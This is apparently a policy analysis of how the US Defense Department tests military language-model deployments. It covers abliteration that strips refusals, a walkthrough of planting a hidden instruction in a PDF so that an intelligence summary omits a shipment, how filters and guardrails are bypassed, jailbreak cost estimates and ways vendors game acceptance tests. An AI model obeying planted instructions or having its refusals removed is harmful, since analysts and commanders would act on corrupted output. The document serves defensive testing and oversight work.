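Abliteration also lowered the refusal rate on a separate set of non-military harmful requests, from about 95% to 57% in the highlighted version and to 10% in the version that answered 93% of the veterans' questions. FitzGerald and colleagues want to remove only the refusals that hinder soldiers and to keep other protections, such as those against revealing personal information. Abliteration seems too imprecise for that. They would rather train a military model without the data that teaches it to refuse, but they have not yet shown that this would preserve the other protections.

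The tests of abliteration on EdgeRunner 20B measured refusals and task performance, but not resistance to prompt injection. Civilian results suggest that abliteration could weaken this resistance in two ways. Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google found that models that followed instructions better were sometimes easier to hijack, so a model trained to comply with everything might also comply with instructions in a planted document. Refusals can also act as a second barrier, because a model that falls for an injection may still refuse to do damage. A model that never refuses lacks this barrier, even if it is no easier to fool. Running the same injection attacks on EdgeRunner 20B before and after abliteration would take fairly little work and would be more useful to DOD than another refusal benchmark.

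### How the threat model changes

A military deployment changes the attacker's resources, access, knowledge and goals. Most of these changes have to be inferred from civilian results, because the military exercises above did not test them.

A state has more time and more skilled people than most of the attackers in civilian tests. Contestants and bounty hunters report what they find, and the vendor can then fix it. An intelligence service would keep a working attack secret until it needed to use it, so the vendor might never see an example to train against.

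Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, let this attacker practice white-box attacks. The military models EdgeRunner 20B and EdgeRunner Medium are built on gpt-oss-20b and Mistral Small 3.2, which are both open-weight. An opponent can't download the military versions but can optimize attacks on the models they were built from. It is unknown how many of those attacks would still work after the extra military training. Jain and colleagues found that recorded attacks worked far better on the model they were developed against than on other models. The success rate on a retrained version of the same model would probably fall somewhere between.

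A closed network protects a model from probing by outsiders. Most of the adaptive attacks in the civilian re-tests used the target's response to each attempt to improve the next one, but an outsider whose document ends up on a classified network cannot see the model's responses. The success rates in those studies therefore probably overstate what an outsider could achieve without that feedback, unless the outsider has a good copy of the model to practice on.

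Classified networks still take in foreign text, because collecting it is much of what intelligence agencies do. OpenAI has an agreement with the Department of War to deploy its models in classified environments, where some of the documents will come from opponents. GenAI.mil, which handles only unclassified work, is more exposed. Gemini for Government adds relevant documents to its prompt and checks its answers against Google Search. The department says this reduces made-up answers, and it may well do so, but it could also let anyone who can publish a web page feed text to the model.

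Authorized users also pose a risk. A hostile user can try jailbreaks from inside the network, or tell an outside accomplice which model is in use and how it responds to test documents, giving the accomplice feedback that the closed network would otherwise block. Users can also carelessly paste a foreign document into the chat window, where even a system like CaMeL would treat it as part of a trusted request.

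Finally, a state may prefer to make an opponent's reports slightly wrong rather than steal anything. Such an attack leaves no missing file or strange email for anyone to notice.

### One planted document in an intelligence summary

Suppose an analyst asks an assistant each morning to summarize foreign reports about a port. An opponent wants the summary to leave out a shipment, so it publishes a believable trade bulletin as a PDF with a hidden instruction not to mention the shipment. The assistant can search a document collection and write text, but it can't send messages or run code.

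Before the model reads a PDF, software extracts the text. *CrackedPDFs* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of attack, notes that the page's layout or the way the file displays a passage may reveal that the passage is suspect. The model receives only plain text, without those clues. The four families of guardrail generally start from the extracted text, so they lack the clues too. Ordinary software could compare the extracted text with what a person would see on the page.

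The bulletin then has to be among the few documents the assistant retrieves. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) explains that an assistant will rarely retrieve a planted item unless the attacker has optimized it, because harmless documents are nearly always closer to the user's question. The attacker in that study adds text solely to raise the item's rank. The attacker needs no access to the language model's parameters but must be able to query the model that measures similarity. An opponent can't query the copy of that similarity model on a closed network, though the same model may be publicly available.

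If the bulletin gets this far, it may face all four families of guardrail.

- A filter checks it for planted instructions. Military documents are full of legitimate instructions about handling, distribution and reporting, so a strict filter would raise many false alarms. Adaptive attacks got past filters in most of the test cases run by Nasr and colleagues.
- Instructions in the prompt tell the model to treat the bulletin as data, and the model's training may also help it ignore commands there. Nasr and colleagues nearly always got past guardrails of these two kinds, but newer models such as Gemini 4 Argon are much harder to hijack.
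- Hidden checks vary. MELON compares an agent's tool calls, so it would have nothing to compare while the model is simply writing a summary. Data Sentinel examines the text itself and might catch the instruction.

A system-level defense has little to restrict here, because the output is a fluent summary with nothing forbidden in it. An output filter could detect the omission only by checking the summary against the sources.

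The closest civilian parallel is *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), which studies models that help security staff read computer logs. An outside attacker with no password sends traffic to a public server, which records it in a log that the model later reads. The attacker wants the model to label an attack harmless or leave it out of a summary. As in the port example, the model has no tools, and the damage comes from what the human reader decides or fails to do.

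The bulletin succeeds only if it gets through every stage. With $p_r$ as the chance of retrieval, $p_f$ as the chance that a retrieved bulletin passes the filter, and $p_m$ as the chance that the model then obeys it, the overall chance is

$$p = p_r \times p_f \times p_m$$

With invented values of 20%, 70% and 30%, the product is 4.2%. An opponent who plants 50 such bulletins over a few months would then have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent. No public military study reports real values for the three terms. Multiplying rates from separate civilian tests would also be unreliable, because the rates may not be independent. In the LLMail-Inject contest, emails that slipped past detection were less likely to steer the model.

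The opponent could also leave out the instruction and just lie about the shipment, a method that usually worked for Geng and colleagues. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) argues that current guardrails largely fail to detect such lies, and that Data Sentinel would not raise an alert. However, the same paper cites an experiment by Thornton (2026) in which comments falsely stating that code had already passed an audit made no significant difference to the verdicts of eight code-review models. The results probably differ because a code reviewer can check the claim against the code, whereas the model that Geng and colleagues tested had only its source documents. The analyst's assistant would therefore be harder to deceive if it had several independent reports on the same port.

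## What US defense rules require before acceptance

A commercial model intended for GenAI.mil must meet the rules for cloud hosting, DOD's own AI policies and the requirements in the annual defense authorization act. The hosting rules include no tests of how a model behaves. The act requires testing, and one section specifically mentions jailbreaks and prompt injection, but DOD decides how hard the testers should try. A House proposal for next year would add "adversarial testing" but does not specify whether trying a list of old jailbreaks would count.

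### Cloud authorization

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) sets common security requirements for the cloud services that federal agencies use. DOD's Impact Levels add stricter requirements for more sensitive data. These requirements cover areas such as who can log in, how the provider encrypts data and how it responds to a break-in. Assessors also run penetration tests, which are authorized attempts to break into the service, but these usually target accounts, servers and the barriers between customers.

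These checks would not show whether a model obeys instructions in a planted invoice. This step does not include an adaptive attack on the model, and an assessor who followed the usual procedure would have little reason to try one.

Congress treats hosting and model testing as separate matters. AGORA, a public database of AI laws, reproduces one section of the current authorization act as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025). The section lists what DOD's future framework for assessing models must contain, with FedRAMP compliance under one item and model testing procedures under another. A vendor's Impact Level 5 authorization covers only hosting.

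The same act sets mandatory timelines for the officials who authorize cloud services, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Faster authorization is welcome where the checks are routine, but an official working to a deadline is unlikely to add a test that no rule requires.

### Responsible AI and the January 2026 strategy

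DOD's general policy on AI starts from five ethical principles it adopted in February 2020. One of them, reliability, commits the department to testing the safety, security and effectiveness of each system within well-defined uses. This permits testing with adaptive attacks, but the principle doesn't mention attackers. Because it assumes well-defined uses, it also suits a program that finds vehicles in drone footage better than a chat assistant, which the same person may use for tasks as different as filling in a travel form and reviewing a supplier's bid.

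"Responsible AI" is DOD's name for putting the principles into practice. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026, traces how the policy developed. A 2022 plan split the work into 64 tasks. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer writes the guidance, and the military services and defense agencies carry it out. The officer's Responsible AI Division is responsible for speeding up adoption by building trust through assessment, testing and monitoring, and for reducing policy and regulatory barriers. These duties will sometimes conflict, most obviously when testers find a serious weakness in a model that people are waiting to use.

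Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy, as GAO describes it, clarified that Responsible AI means using models free of usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. The strategy also made "objectivity" a primary criterion for buying a model. The first point restates DOD's position in its dispute with Anthropic, and neither point protects users against outsiders.

*The NDAA*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), quotes the strategy's statement that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which a model behaves as the people responsible for it intend. "Imperfect alignment" usually refers to faults in the model itself, which are a somewhat different problem from an outsider hijacking the model. An official in a hurry could easily read the statement as covering both.

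Adopting models quickly can also improve security. In Google DeepMind's tests, Gemini 4 Argon was much harder to hijack than the older Gemini 3.6 Flash, so a department that spent a year examining the newer model would leave its staff on the more vulnerable one. This supports replacing models quickly, but only if someone has already run the adaptive attack that shows which model is harder to hijack. The strategy's sentence compares two risks as if DOD already knew the size of both.

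A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 also gave Hegseth and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until early October, to revise their procurement processes for "rapid onboarding" of the most advanced models from several vendors. Basumallik and colleagues found it unclear how this revision would fit with the slower assessment work that Congress had already ordered.

### Section 1512: a policy that names the attacks

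Congress sets DOD policy and authorizes the department's spending each year in a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The act for fiscal 2026 became law on December 18, 2025. Of its sections on AI, the one reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) deals most directly with attacks on guardrails. It gave DOD 180 days to adopt a department-wide policy on AI security. The policy must address threats including "adversarial prompt injection", "model jailbreaks", data leaks and the copying of models. It must also set standards for testing and monitoring to keep systems resilient against "corruption and unauthorized manipulation".

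DOD could satisfy all of these requirements with a static test. For example, the policy could require vendors to report how their models did against AgentDojo's fixed attack. GPT-5 Mini resisted that attack completely, but an adaptive attack usually succeeded against it. Such a policy would include a testing standard that addresses prompt injection, and GPT-5 Mini would pass. The law's wording would also allow DOD to require adaptive attacks, so whoever drafts the policy decides whether to include them.

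Section 1512 also requires a review of DOD's AI security practices, with a report to the armed services committees by August 31, 2026. The report must identify gaps in protection, assess the risks from AI software that staff use without authorization, and analyze commercial products that could defend AI systems while they run. The filters that failed in the re-tests are roughly this kind of product, and a reviewer who relied on vendors' own figures could recommend one in good faith.

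### Section 1513: requirements for contractors

According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), DOD must write a security framework for AI and then amend its contract rules, or do something similar, so that the framework binds any firm that develops, deploys, stores or hosts AI under a DOD agreement. Section 1513 could eventually have more force than section 1512, because a contractor who ignores a contract term can lose money.

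The framework required by section 1513 must cover insider threats, poisoned training data, theft and "adversarial tampering with artificial intelligence systems". A planted invoice may not count as tampering, because it changes only what the model reads, not the model's parameters, and section 1512 lists tampering, injection and jailbreaks as separate threats. But section 1513 also requires the framework to cover "all relevant aspects" of AI security, and leaving out prompt injection would be odd. Section 1513 therefore also permits an adaptive attack, though its text supports this less clearly than section 1512 does.

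(The Congressional Research Service summary seems to mix the two sections up. It puts counterfeit parts and data poisoning under section 1512, but in the text of the act they are in section 1513.)

Security requirements are supposed to be proportional to the harm that theft or tampering would cause. For the most capable AI systems, contractors must provide protection similar to that of national security systems. DOD must also weigh how much the requirements reduce the risks against how much they slow AI development and deployment. Basumallik and colleagues contrast this with the January strategy, which had in effect settled the result beforehand. They think Congress may have to keep checking that DOD weighs the two properly.

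Adaptive testing, at least, looks inexpensive relative to the contracts involved. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues paid about $20,000 for expert attacks, or 0.01% of the $200 million ceiling on Anthropic's 2025 agreement with DOD. A full test of a government product would cost more because the testers would need clearances and access to the real system, but even a hundred times as much would be 1% of such a contract. Delay is the more serious objection, and its length depends on the kind of attack.

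### Section 1533: assessing models already in use

Section 1533 created a team, headed by the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, to develop a standard framework for assessing the models DOD uses. The framework must include performance standards, testing procedures and security requirements. The team must also write guidelines for evaluating models that DOD is considering, and match the level of assessment to the risk of each use.

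AGORA's text sets no pass mark, and it doesn't specify which attacks a model should face or what happens to a system that does badly. Basumallik and colleagues find this partly understandable, because a threshold written into law could soon be out of date and hard to change. That seems right for a number such as "no more than 5% of test cases". It is a weaker reason for not specifying the kind of attacker, because the difference between a fixed list of attacks and someone trying to beat the system does not go out of date.

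One provision lets DOD meet the framework's requirements with assessments by other federal agencies. CAISI, for example, has run adaptive hijacking tests. If DOD accepted such work, it could get a good adaptive test without building its own team, but it would still need to check that CAISI had tested the version it was buying.

DOD has until June 1, 2027 to finish the framework and until January 1, 2028 to assess its major AI systems. It put ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government on GenAI.mil nine months before the framework is due, so the standard assessment will cover products that millions of people may have been using for over a year. If the assessors find that one of these products is easy to hijack, DOD will have to decide whether to withdraw a tool its staff are used to, which is much harder than not buying it.

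A "major" system must have at least 500 DOD users a year, support military operations or ordinary functions of the department, and be part of, or materially affect, an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. Systems used solely for research or testing are excluded. GenAI.mil easily has enough users and probably meets the other conditions. A tool that 40 intelligence analysts use to summarize foreign reports has too few users to qualify, even if much depends on the summaries. Basumallik and colleagues similarly note that some of the most powerful systems might be open to only a few people.

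### Other parts of the act

The act's clearest ban on particular models is based on their origin and requires no test. Section 1532 prohibits DOD from using AI from DeepSeek or from companies in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, with case-by-case waivers for research, evaluation and some national security work. A Cyber Command operator who wanted to switch to a Chinese model would now presumably need a waiver. CAISI's finding that agents built on DeepSeek's models are easier to hijack somewhat supports the ban. But origin is only a rough guide to how well a model resists attack, since Google DeepMind's agents did equally well against DeepSeek's model and the American Gemini 3.6 Flash.

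A separate part of the act covers the intelligence agencies. Section 6603 requires testing standards for common uses of AI and, as the Congressional Research Service quotes it, lists nine qualities to evaluate: "performance, efficacy, safety, fairness, transparency, accountability, appropriateness, lawfulness, and trustworthiness". The list does not include security, and although an agency could include adaptive attacks in its tests of safety or trustworthiness, the list does not require it to. Section 6601 has the National Security Agency (NSA) write guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by foreign states. That guidance might cover prompt injection, depending on how broadly the agency interprets sabotage.

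### Which deadlines DOD has met

| Due | What DOD must do | Section | What Congress receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1, 2026 | Set up a committee on future advanced AI | 1535 | A report by January 31, 2027 |
| June 1, 2026 | Set up the model assessment team | 1533 | A briefing within 30 days of completion |
| June 16, 2026 | Adopt the AI security policy | 1512 | No separate notice |
| June 16, 2026 | Report progress on the contractor framework | 1513 | The progress report |
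| August 31, 2026 | Report on its AI security practices | 1512 | The report |
| January 1, 2027 | Choose lead organizations for different uses of AI | 1533 | A briefing within 30 days of completion |
| June 1, 2027 | Finish the assessment framework | 1533 | A briefing within 30 days of completion |
| January 1, 2028 | Assess all major AI systems | 1533 | A briefing within 30 days of completion |

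Five of these deadlines have passed, and it is unclear from the public record whether DOD met them. As of June 30, three months after the deadline for the committee on advanced AI, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign that the committee existed. They don't report whether DOD met the June deadlines for the policy, the assessment team and the progress report. None of the three sections on security and assessment requires DOD to publish anything, so the lack of an announcement is only weak evidence of a missed deadline.

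Section 1513 sets a deadline only for the progress report and leaves DOD to propose a timetable for the contractor framework. A vendor signing a contract today therefore can't tell from the act when the new security terms will arrive.

### The House proposal for fiscal 2027

In May 2026 the leaders of the House Armed Services Committee released draft text for the next defense authorization act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. The part on cyber and technology is in the committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. Section 1512 of the draft, which is unrelated to section 1512 of the current law, would create a framework for putting new models on platforms such as GenAI.mil within 30 days of their public release.

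The framework would have to include security testing, "including adversarial testing". That goes further than anything in the 2026 act, but the draft doesn't define adversarial testing. Researchers use the term for anything from running a downloaded list of jailbreaks to months of work by specialists. The draft also requires DOD to establish the capability for such testing, but it doesn't require every model to undergo it or reach a given score before release to users. An adaptive attack would be an obvious way to comply, but a static test would probably comply too.

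Thirty days is enough time to run some adaptive attacks. Successful search attacks in the re-tests took few queries, so a prepared team could run one in the first week. Human testing is harder to fit in, since Anthropic's closed bounty alone lasted two months. The thirty days would start when the public gets the model, which is when a foreign intelligence service can start practicing attacks on it.

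To save time, the draft encourages "common control inheritance", in which a new system gets credit for protections that its platform already has. This makes sense for encryption and access controls, which stay the same when DOD replaces one model with another. But resistance to injection depends largely on the model, so an inherited authorization should not be taken as evidence that a new model resists injection.

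The reporting requirements also emphasize speed. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer would have to measure how long DOD takes to evaluate, authorize, deploy and update models, and report each year on progress toward the 30-day goal. The draft also calls for a registry of each system's version, performance and security status, which would be a natural place to record an attack success rate. But the annual report would have to include only the time, and officials usually pay most attention to the number they have to report.

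Section 1501 of the draft, which covers the period after acceptance, would set up a single program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across DOD. Incidents would include any event in which an AI system operates "outside approved safety, legal, or mission guardrails". Vulnerabilities would include exploitable weaknesses that could lead to unauthorized behavior, so a working jailbreak would be reportable even if nobody had misused it.

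For the most serious category, which calls for a department-wide response, DOD would need a written plan of correction. It would then have to confirm that the fixes were in place before anyone continued using the system. This is the closest the draft comes to setting a condition that a model must meet, though it applies only after somebody has found the problem. The draft doesn't require the confirmation to include a new attack on the fix. Without one, DOD could block the exact text in the report and still be vulnerable to a paraphrase.

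The draft would let service members, civilian staff, contractors and subcontractors report in good faith without reprisal from DOD. It doesn't mention independent researchers, who produced many of the results in the re-tests. DOD would also send Congress an unclassified report each year through 2031 with the number of incidents and vulnerabilities. These counts would be a real improvement on the current lack of military data, though a rise might mean only that more people had started to look.

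Neither provision is law. Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version of the defense act on July 14 over the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026). The House passed its version eight days later, 216 to 212 (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026). On December 3, Senate Majority Leader John Thune filed a motion to advance an empty "shell" bill that could carry the defense act and a stopgap measure to fund the government beyond December 11. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that talks were progressing but had not settled military funding or limits on operations against Iran. If no version passes before the new Congress meets on January 3, the sponsors will have to start again.

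The May draft might also differ from what the negotiators are now discussing. In July, Basumallik and colleagues found provisions on AI incident and vulnerability reporting in both the House and Senate bills, which makes something like section 1501 more likely to become law. The 30-day framework and its adversarial testing are less certain to survive. Section numbers tend to change as a bill moves through committee, so searching by subject is a safer way to find either in the final act.

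### Who would carry out the tests

A requirement for adaptive attacks would achieve little without people able to carry them out. Section 1507 of the 2026 act protects some of these people by forbidding the defense secretary to eliminate certain cyber assessment capabilities or red teams that support operational testing without first giving Congress a specified certification. Akin's *Cyber Protections Set to Advance in Must-Pass Defense Legislation*, a law firm's summary, describes the protected teams as NSA-certified.

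These teams specialize in breaking into networks. They are used to thinking like an opponent and, unlike most contestants in the civilian studies, they know military systems. But getting a model to ignore its guardrails is a different skill. Section 1507 doesn't add specialists in that skill or require the teams to attack language models, though it keeps a capability that DOD could use for adaptive attacks.

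DOD has meanwhile shrunk the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which checks how major systems perform under realistic conditions before DOD buys them in quantity. Khlaaf's criticism that DOD had halved the office refers to a May 2025 order by Hegseth, which set its staff at 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive. Those 46 people have to cover aircraft, ships and missiles as well as AI. They don't conduct every test themselves, but they have to decide whether a test was hard enough, and a small office will find it difficult to build expertise in attacks that change every few months.

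The office of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer would be in charge of both the assessment framework and the House's 30-day process. GAO concluded that the office faces related challenges with its Responsible AI workforce and with collaboration across DOD. It recommended that the office address its staffing needs and define roles, responsibilities and a meeting schedule for the forum where DOD's components discuss Responsible AI. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering DOD to carry out earlier recommendations on similar AI issues.

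The office has also moved down the hierarchy. Its head reported to the deputy defense secretary until August 2025, and the office is now under the undersecretary for research and engineering. This might bring it closer to technical experts, but it could also make it harder for the office to insist on a difficult test when a military service wants a model immediately. DOD had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, before most of the growth in GenAI.mil. The services and agencies now have to find their own staff to carry out the guidance for each use.

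### The British approach

The UK Ministry of Defence published its main rules on AI in a single directive, JSP 936, in November 2024. The directive applies to AI throughout British defense and makes named senior officers accountable for its safe and responsible use. An American program manager has to piece the requirements together from cloud rules, department policies and several sections of an annual act, some of which DOD has yet to turn into instructions. The British arrangement at least makes it easier to identify who accepted the risk. But rules broad enough to cover both an image classifier and a chat assistant can't specify much about how to attack either, so a British buyer who wants an adaptive test would be wise to write it into the contract.

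## Designing an acceptance test around adaptive attacks

An **acceptance test** is a test that a buyer requires a system to pass before accepting delivery or putting it into use. US law leaves DOD to decide how hard the attacks in such a test should be, so a program office that wants adaptive attacks has to write them into its contract. Published guidance covers most of the terms the office would need, but it gives few numbers and is written mostly for AI developers, so a military buyer has to infer the rest from civilian evidence.

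### Terms for the contract

In the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, a developer starts by writing down what its guardrails must prevent and which attackers they must stop. It then lists the guardrails, collects evidence that they work (partly from outside testers), plans regular reassessments and decides whether all of this is enough. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) applies similar steps to an imaginary company. Three of the paper's six authors work at the institute, so the two sources are not independent.

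The table separates what these sources and Nasr and colleagues recommend, or did themselves, from what a military buyer would have to infer.

| Term | From a source | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Written threat model | AI Security Institute: state the requirements, attackers and assumptions | For an assistant that reads outside documents, the attacker is a state that can plant a file but cannot see the replies |
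| Attackers who know the guardrails | Nasr and colleagues: give human testers details of every guardrail | The vendor supplies a written description and a test copy that shows each filter's verdict |
| Stated budget | Clymer and colleagues: record results against hours spent | The number of expert hours and queries |
| Automated and human attackers together | Nasr and colleagues: human experts complement automated attacks | Both work on the same scenarios and share notes |
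| Fresh attacks after the last fix | Clymer and colleagues: testers keep looking for holes after release | The final count starts only when the vendor declares the product finished |
| Human checking of judged successes | Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand | People also read a sample of the recorded failures |
| Cap on refusals of legitimate work | Nasr and colleagues: stricter filters would raise more false alarms | The size of the cap |
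| Re-test after changes | AI Security Institute: reassess regularly | Any change to the model, a filter, the standing instructions or the tools triggers a new test |

A military buyer can use the method of Clymer and colleagues but needs to assume a more capable attacker than theirs, who is a novice with less than $30,000. The testers also need a realistic level of knowledge about the guardrail. Nasr and colleagues gave their reinforcement-learning attacker the methods section of each guardrail's paper, which a foreign intelligence service could also read. If a vendor considers its design a trade secret, the testers can sign a confidentiality agreement.

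Nasr and colleagues would object to the budget, because they judge a guardrail by the strongest possible attacker. But a test has to end, and it is at least better to state the limit than to leave it out. Clymer and colleagues plot how many harmful requests each tester gets answered against the hours that tester has spent. A buyer should ask for this curve as well as the final count. If the curve is still climbing when the budget runs out, the testers would probably have got more requests answered with another week.

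The rule about fresh attacks matters because a vendor who receives a list of successful attacks can block those and little else, so replaying them after a fix mainly tests the patch. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) rewrote most of the public jailbreaks they collected for *AI Security Leaderboard*, the technical report behind FAR.AI's jailbreak prices. They did so because vendors patch prompts that circulate widely, but the idea behind a prompt often still works in new wording.

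Timm and colleagues also compared their automated judge's verdicts with people's on 600 answers. The judge wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes, but it missed 23.6% of the real successes. If people check only the answers that the judge flagged, they will not find the successes it missed.

The cap on refusals stops a vendor from passing by blocking everything. The office should measure refusals on its own past work, using the same guardrail settings as in the attack test. The prototype that withstood Anthropic's closed bounty refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so its attack results are weak evidence of how well a usable version would resist attacks.

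Two versions of Grok show why a new model needs a new test. One experienced red-teamer, combining known tricks, found ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four fields that Timm and colleagues tested, the newer version had at least as many universal jailbreaks as the older one. A buyer who re-tested only biological weapons would have wrongly concluded that the newer version was harder to jailbreak in general.

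### Three pass criteria and how a vendor could game them

The simplest criterion is a maximum attack success rate, such as "testers may break no more than 5% of scenarios within the budget", but it is easy to game. A vendor could report the share of attempts instead of the share of scenarios, add scenarios that are easy to defend, or hire weak attackers. If the vendor knows the scenarios in advance, it can train the model on them. It could also recognize the testers' accounts and apply stricter filters to them.

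Most of these tricks fail if the buyer writes the scenarios, keeps them secret and runs the test from ordinary accounts. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) quotes a DOD testing manual that already requires government test data to be "independent of the contractor's training data". Courtney, a Navy lieutenant, was writing about AI performance in general, but the reasoning applies at least as well to attacks.

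**A minimum cost to break** can be compared with what an opponent can afford, but the cost depends on who is searching for the jailbreak. Timm and colleagues found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 among 1,000 random combinations of known tricks, and 385 among 500 combinations that a red-teamer chose by hand.

Timm and colleagues also left out every method that adjusts an attack in response to the target's answers. They concede that such methods can work especially well on the most resistant models. So the figure of over $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol applies only to static attacks, and an adaptive attacker might pay less or more.

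A vendor could raise the measured cost of breaking its product by hiring expensive testers who find nothing, because every wasted dollar makes the product look harder to break. It could also slow the product's replies or keep banning the testers' accounts. Clymer and colleagues leave the accounts open, tell testers when a ban would have occurred, and add the time a separate team needed to get around one. In an injection test, a vendor should get no credit for bans, because an attacker who plants a document has no account to lose.

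**A limit on damage** starts from the assumption that an attack has succeeded. The office lists the worst things the assistant could then do and rejects the system if any of them is unacceptable. To check this, testers replace the model with a program that always obeys the attacker and see what the system-level defenses let through. Unlike the other two criteria, this one doesn't depend on the testers' skill, because they don't have to devise clever attacks.

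The vendor's most effective way to game the test here is to define damage narrowly. An assistant that cannot send email or delete files looks harmless if false summaries don't count as damage. A vendor could also take the test with most tools switched off and switch them on after delivery, or send every risky action to a person who approves them out of habit. The contract should list the permissions the test covered and require a re-test if any are added.

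The three criteria suit different decisions. A limit on damage should probably be required for any agent that can act. A maximum attack success rate covers the harm that permissions can't prevent, such as a slanted summary. Cost to break is most useful for choosing between vendors on a given date, because one published jailbreak can make an earlier estimate meaningless.

### An invented test of a document-reading assistant

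Suppose a contracting office wants an assistant that reads suppliers' bids and writes a comparison for the contracting officer. The assistant can search the folder of bids but can't send anything. The office worries about a supplier that works for a foreign intelligence service. This supplier can hide text in its own bid and practice on the public version of the model, but it never sees the comparison. It wants the assistant either to leave out a fact that would disqualify its bid or to overstate a rival's price.

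The office writes 60 scenarios, each with a different question, set of bids and attacker's goal, modeled on a random sample of past contracts. Six experts and an automated search attack the finished product. They know the guardrails and can see every reply, though the real supplier could not. Each scenario gets four expert hours and 500 queries. Two reviewers compare the summaries with the bids and decide whether an attack worked. The office also runs 500 past requests with no attack and allows the product to refuse at most ten, or 2%.

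The expert work comes to 240 hours. At about $139 an hour, which is what experts cost in the study by Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, it would cost about $33,000, though testers with security clearances would cost more.

Suppose the testers break none of the 60, and let $p$ be the share of all such scenarios that this team could break within this budget. Setting $(1-p)^{60}$ to 5%, as in the earlier calculation for 300 attacks, gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

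$$p = 1-0.05^{1/60} \approx 4.9\%$$

So that attacker could still break about 5% of the office's scenarios. This estimate doesn't cover stronger attackers. Google DeepMind's attack on Gemini 4 Argon, for instance, worked only with a newer attacking model.

Meanwhile the vendor offers a clean score on 300 stock prompts, which by the same formula gives a limit of 1%.

| | Vendor's test | Office's test |
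|---|---|---|
| What counts as one case | One old prompt, sent once | One scenario, with four expert hours and 500 queries |
| Successful attacks | 0 of 300 | 0 of 60 |
| Upper limit at 95% confidence | 1.0% of similar prompts | 4.9% of similar scenarios |
| Attacker's knowledge of the guardrails | None | Full |

The vendor's limit is one-fifth of the office's, but it applies only to prompts like those on the list. A system could get a perfect score on that list and still fail most of the office's scenarios, and the re-tests of GPT-5 Mini found a gap of that kind. The office's 5% limit is therefore much better evidence for accepting the assistant. The office would need about 300 scenarios, or 1,200 expert hours, to lower its limit to 1%.

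The 5% limit also depends on the scenarios being independent. With ten scenarios, each reworded six times, the limit could be as high as about 26%. Human review also matters, because an automated judge that missed 23.6% of successes would raise the limit from 4.9% to 6.4% if each breakable scenario had only one successful attack.

A rule that fails a product after a single break would reject many good products. In a test of 60 scenarios, an assistant with only 2% of scenarios breakable would pass about 30% of the time. If the office allowed two breaks, that assistant would pass about 88% of the time, and one with 10% of scenarios breakable would pass about 5% of the time. Allowing two breaks seems better here because a contracting officer can still check the winning bid before signing, but it would be a bad rule if a single false summary could get somebody killed.

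### Published proposals for DOD

The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes that DOD test models before it awards a contract, with vendors required to take part. The AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, a team in the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, would attack the models, because an outside company could not fully reproduce its knowledge of missions and classified threats. DOD would test models again after deployment and keep the results in a central repository. According to the memo, nobody agrees on how often to repeat such tests, and it recommends that DOD study the question. Re-testing after every change would answer part of that question.

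Most of the memo concerns benchmarks, meaning shared tasks and scores for comparing models. Benchmarks measure accuracy well, but they are static tests of security. A central repository could weaken them further if vendors saw the tasks and trained on them. DOD could avoid this by sharing the scores and keeping the attack scenarios secret. The memo also recommends adding about $10 million a year for testing and research to an existing $10 million. At civilian rates, the extra money would pay for about 300 tests the size of the contracting office's, though it is also meant for staff and simulations.

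Courtney takes the program manager's perspective. Each military service decides which adversarial tests are necessary and how large a sample is enough. If the Air Force certifies a model, the Navy has no obligation even to read the evidence. Courtney recommends several tiers of certification and wants adversarial security testing included in operational testing, in which DOD tries out systems under realistic conditions.

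Tiered testing would suit adaptive attacks, because an office could spend 20 hours attacking a tool that formats memos and 2,000 on one that summarizes intelligence. Sharing results between services is harder. A good result for the model itself might carry over from the Air Force to the Navy, but a limit on the damage an attack could do would not carry over if the Navy gave the model different tools.

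### Whether to accept a breakable model

Some people would keep models out of sensitive work until their guardrails hold. Clymer and colleagues apply this rule to commercial developers. They argue that a developer should not release an assistant if its estimated risk is above a set threshold, and that after release it should fix a weakness or restrict access before the risk crosses that threshold. Amodei refused to allow Claude in lethal autonomous weapons partly for similar reasons. The case for waiting is strongest where a mistake is irreversible, since patching the model afterward doesn't help the people it harmed.

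Nasr and colleagues point out that a test can never prove a guardrail holds, because testers can only try hard to break it and fail. The condition "until guardrails hold" can therefore never be met unless it names an attacker and a budget, which make it an ordinary pass criterion for a vendor.

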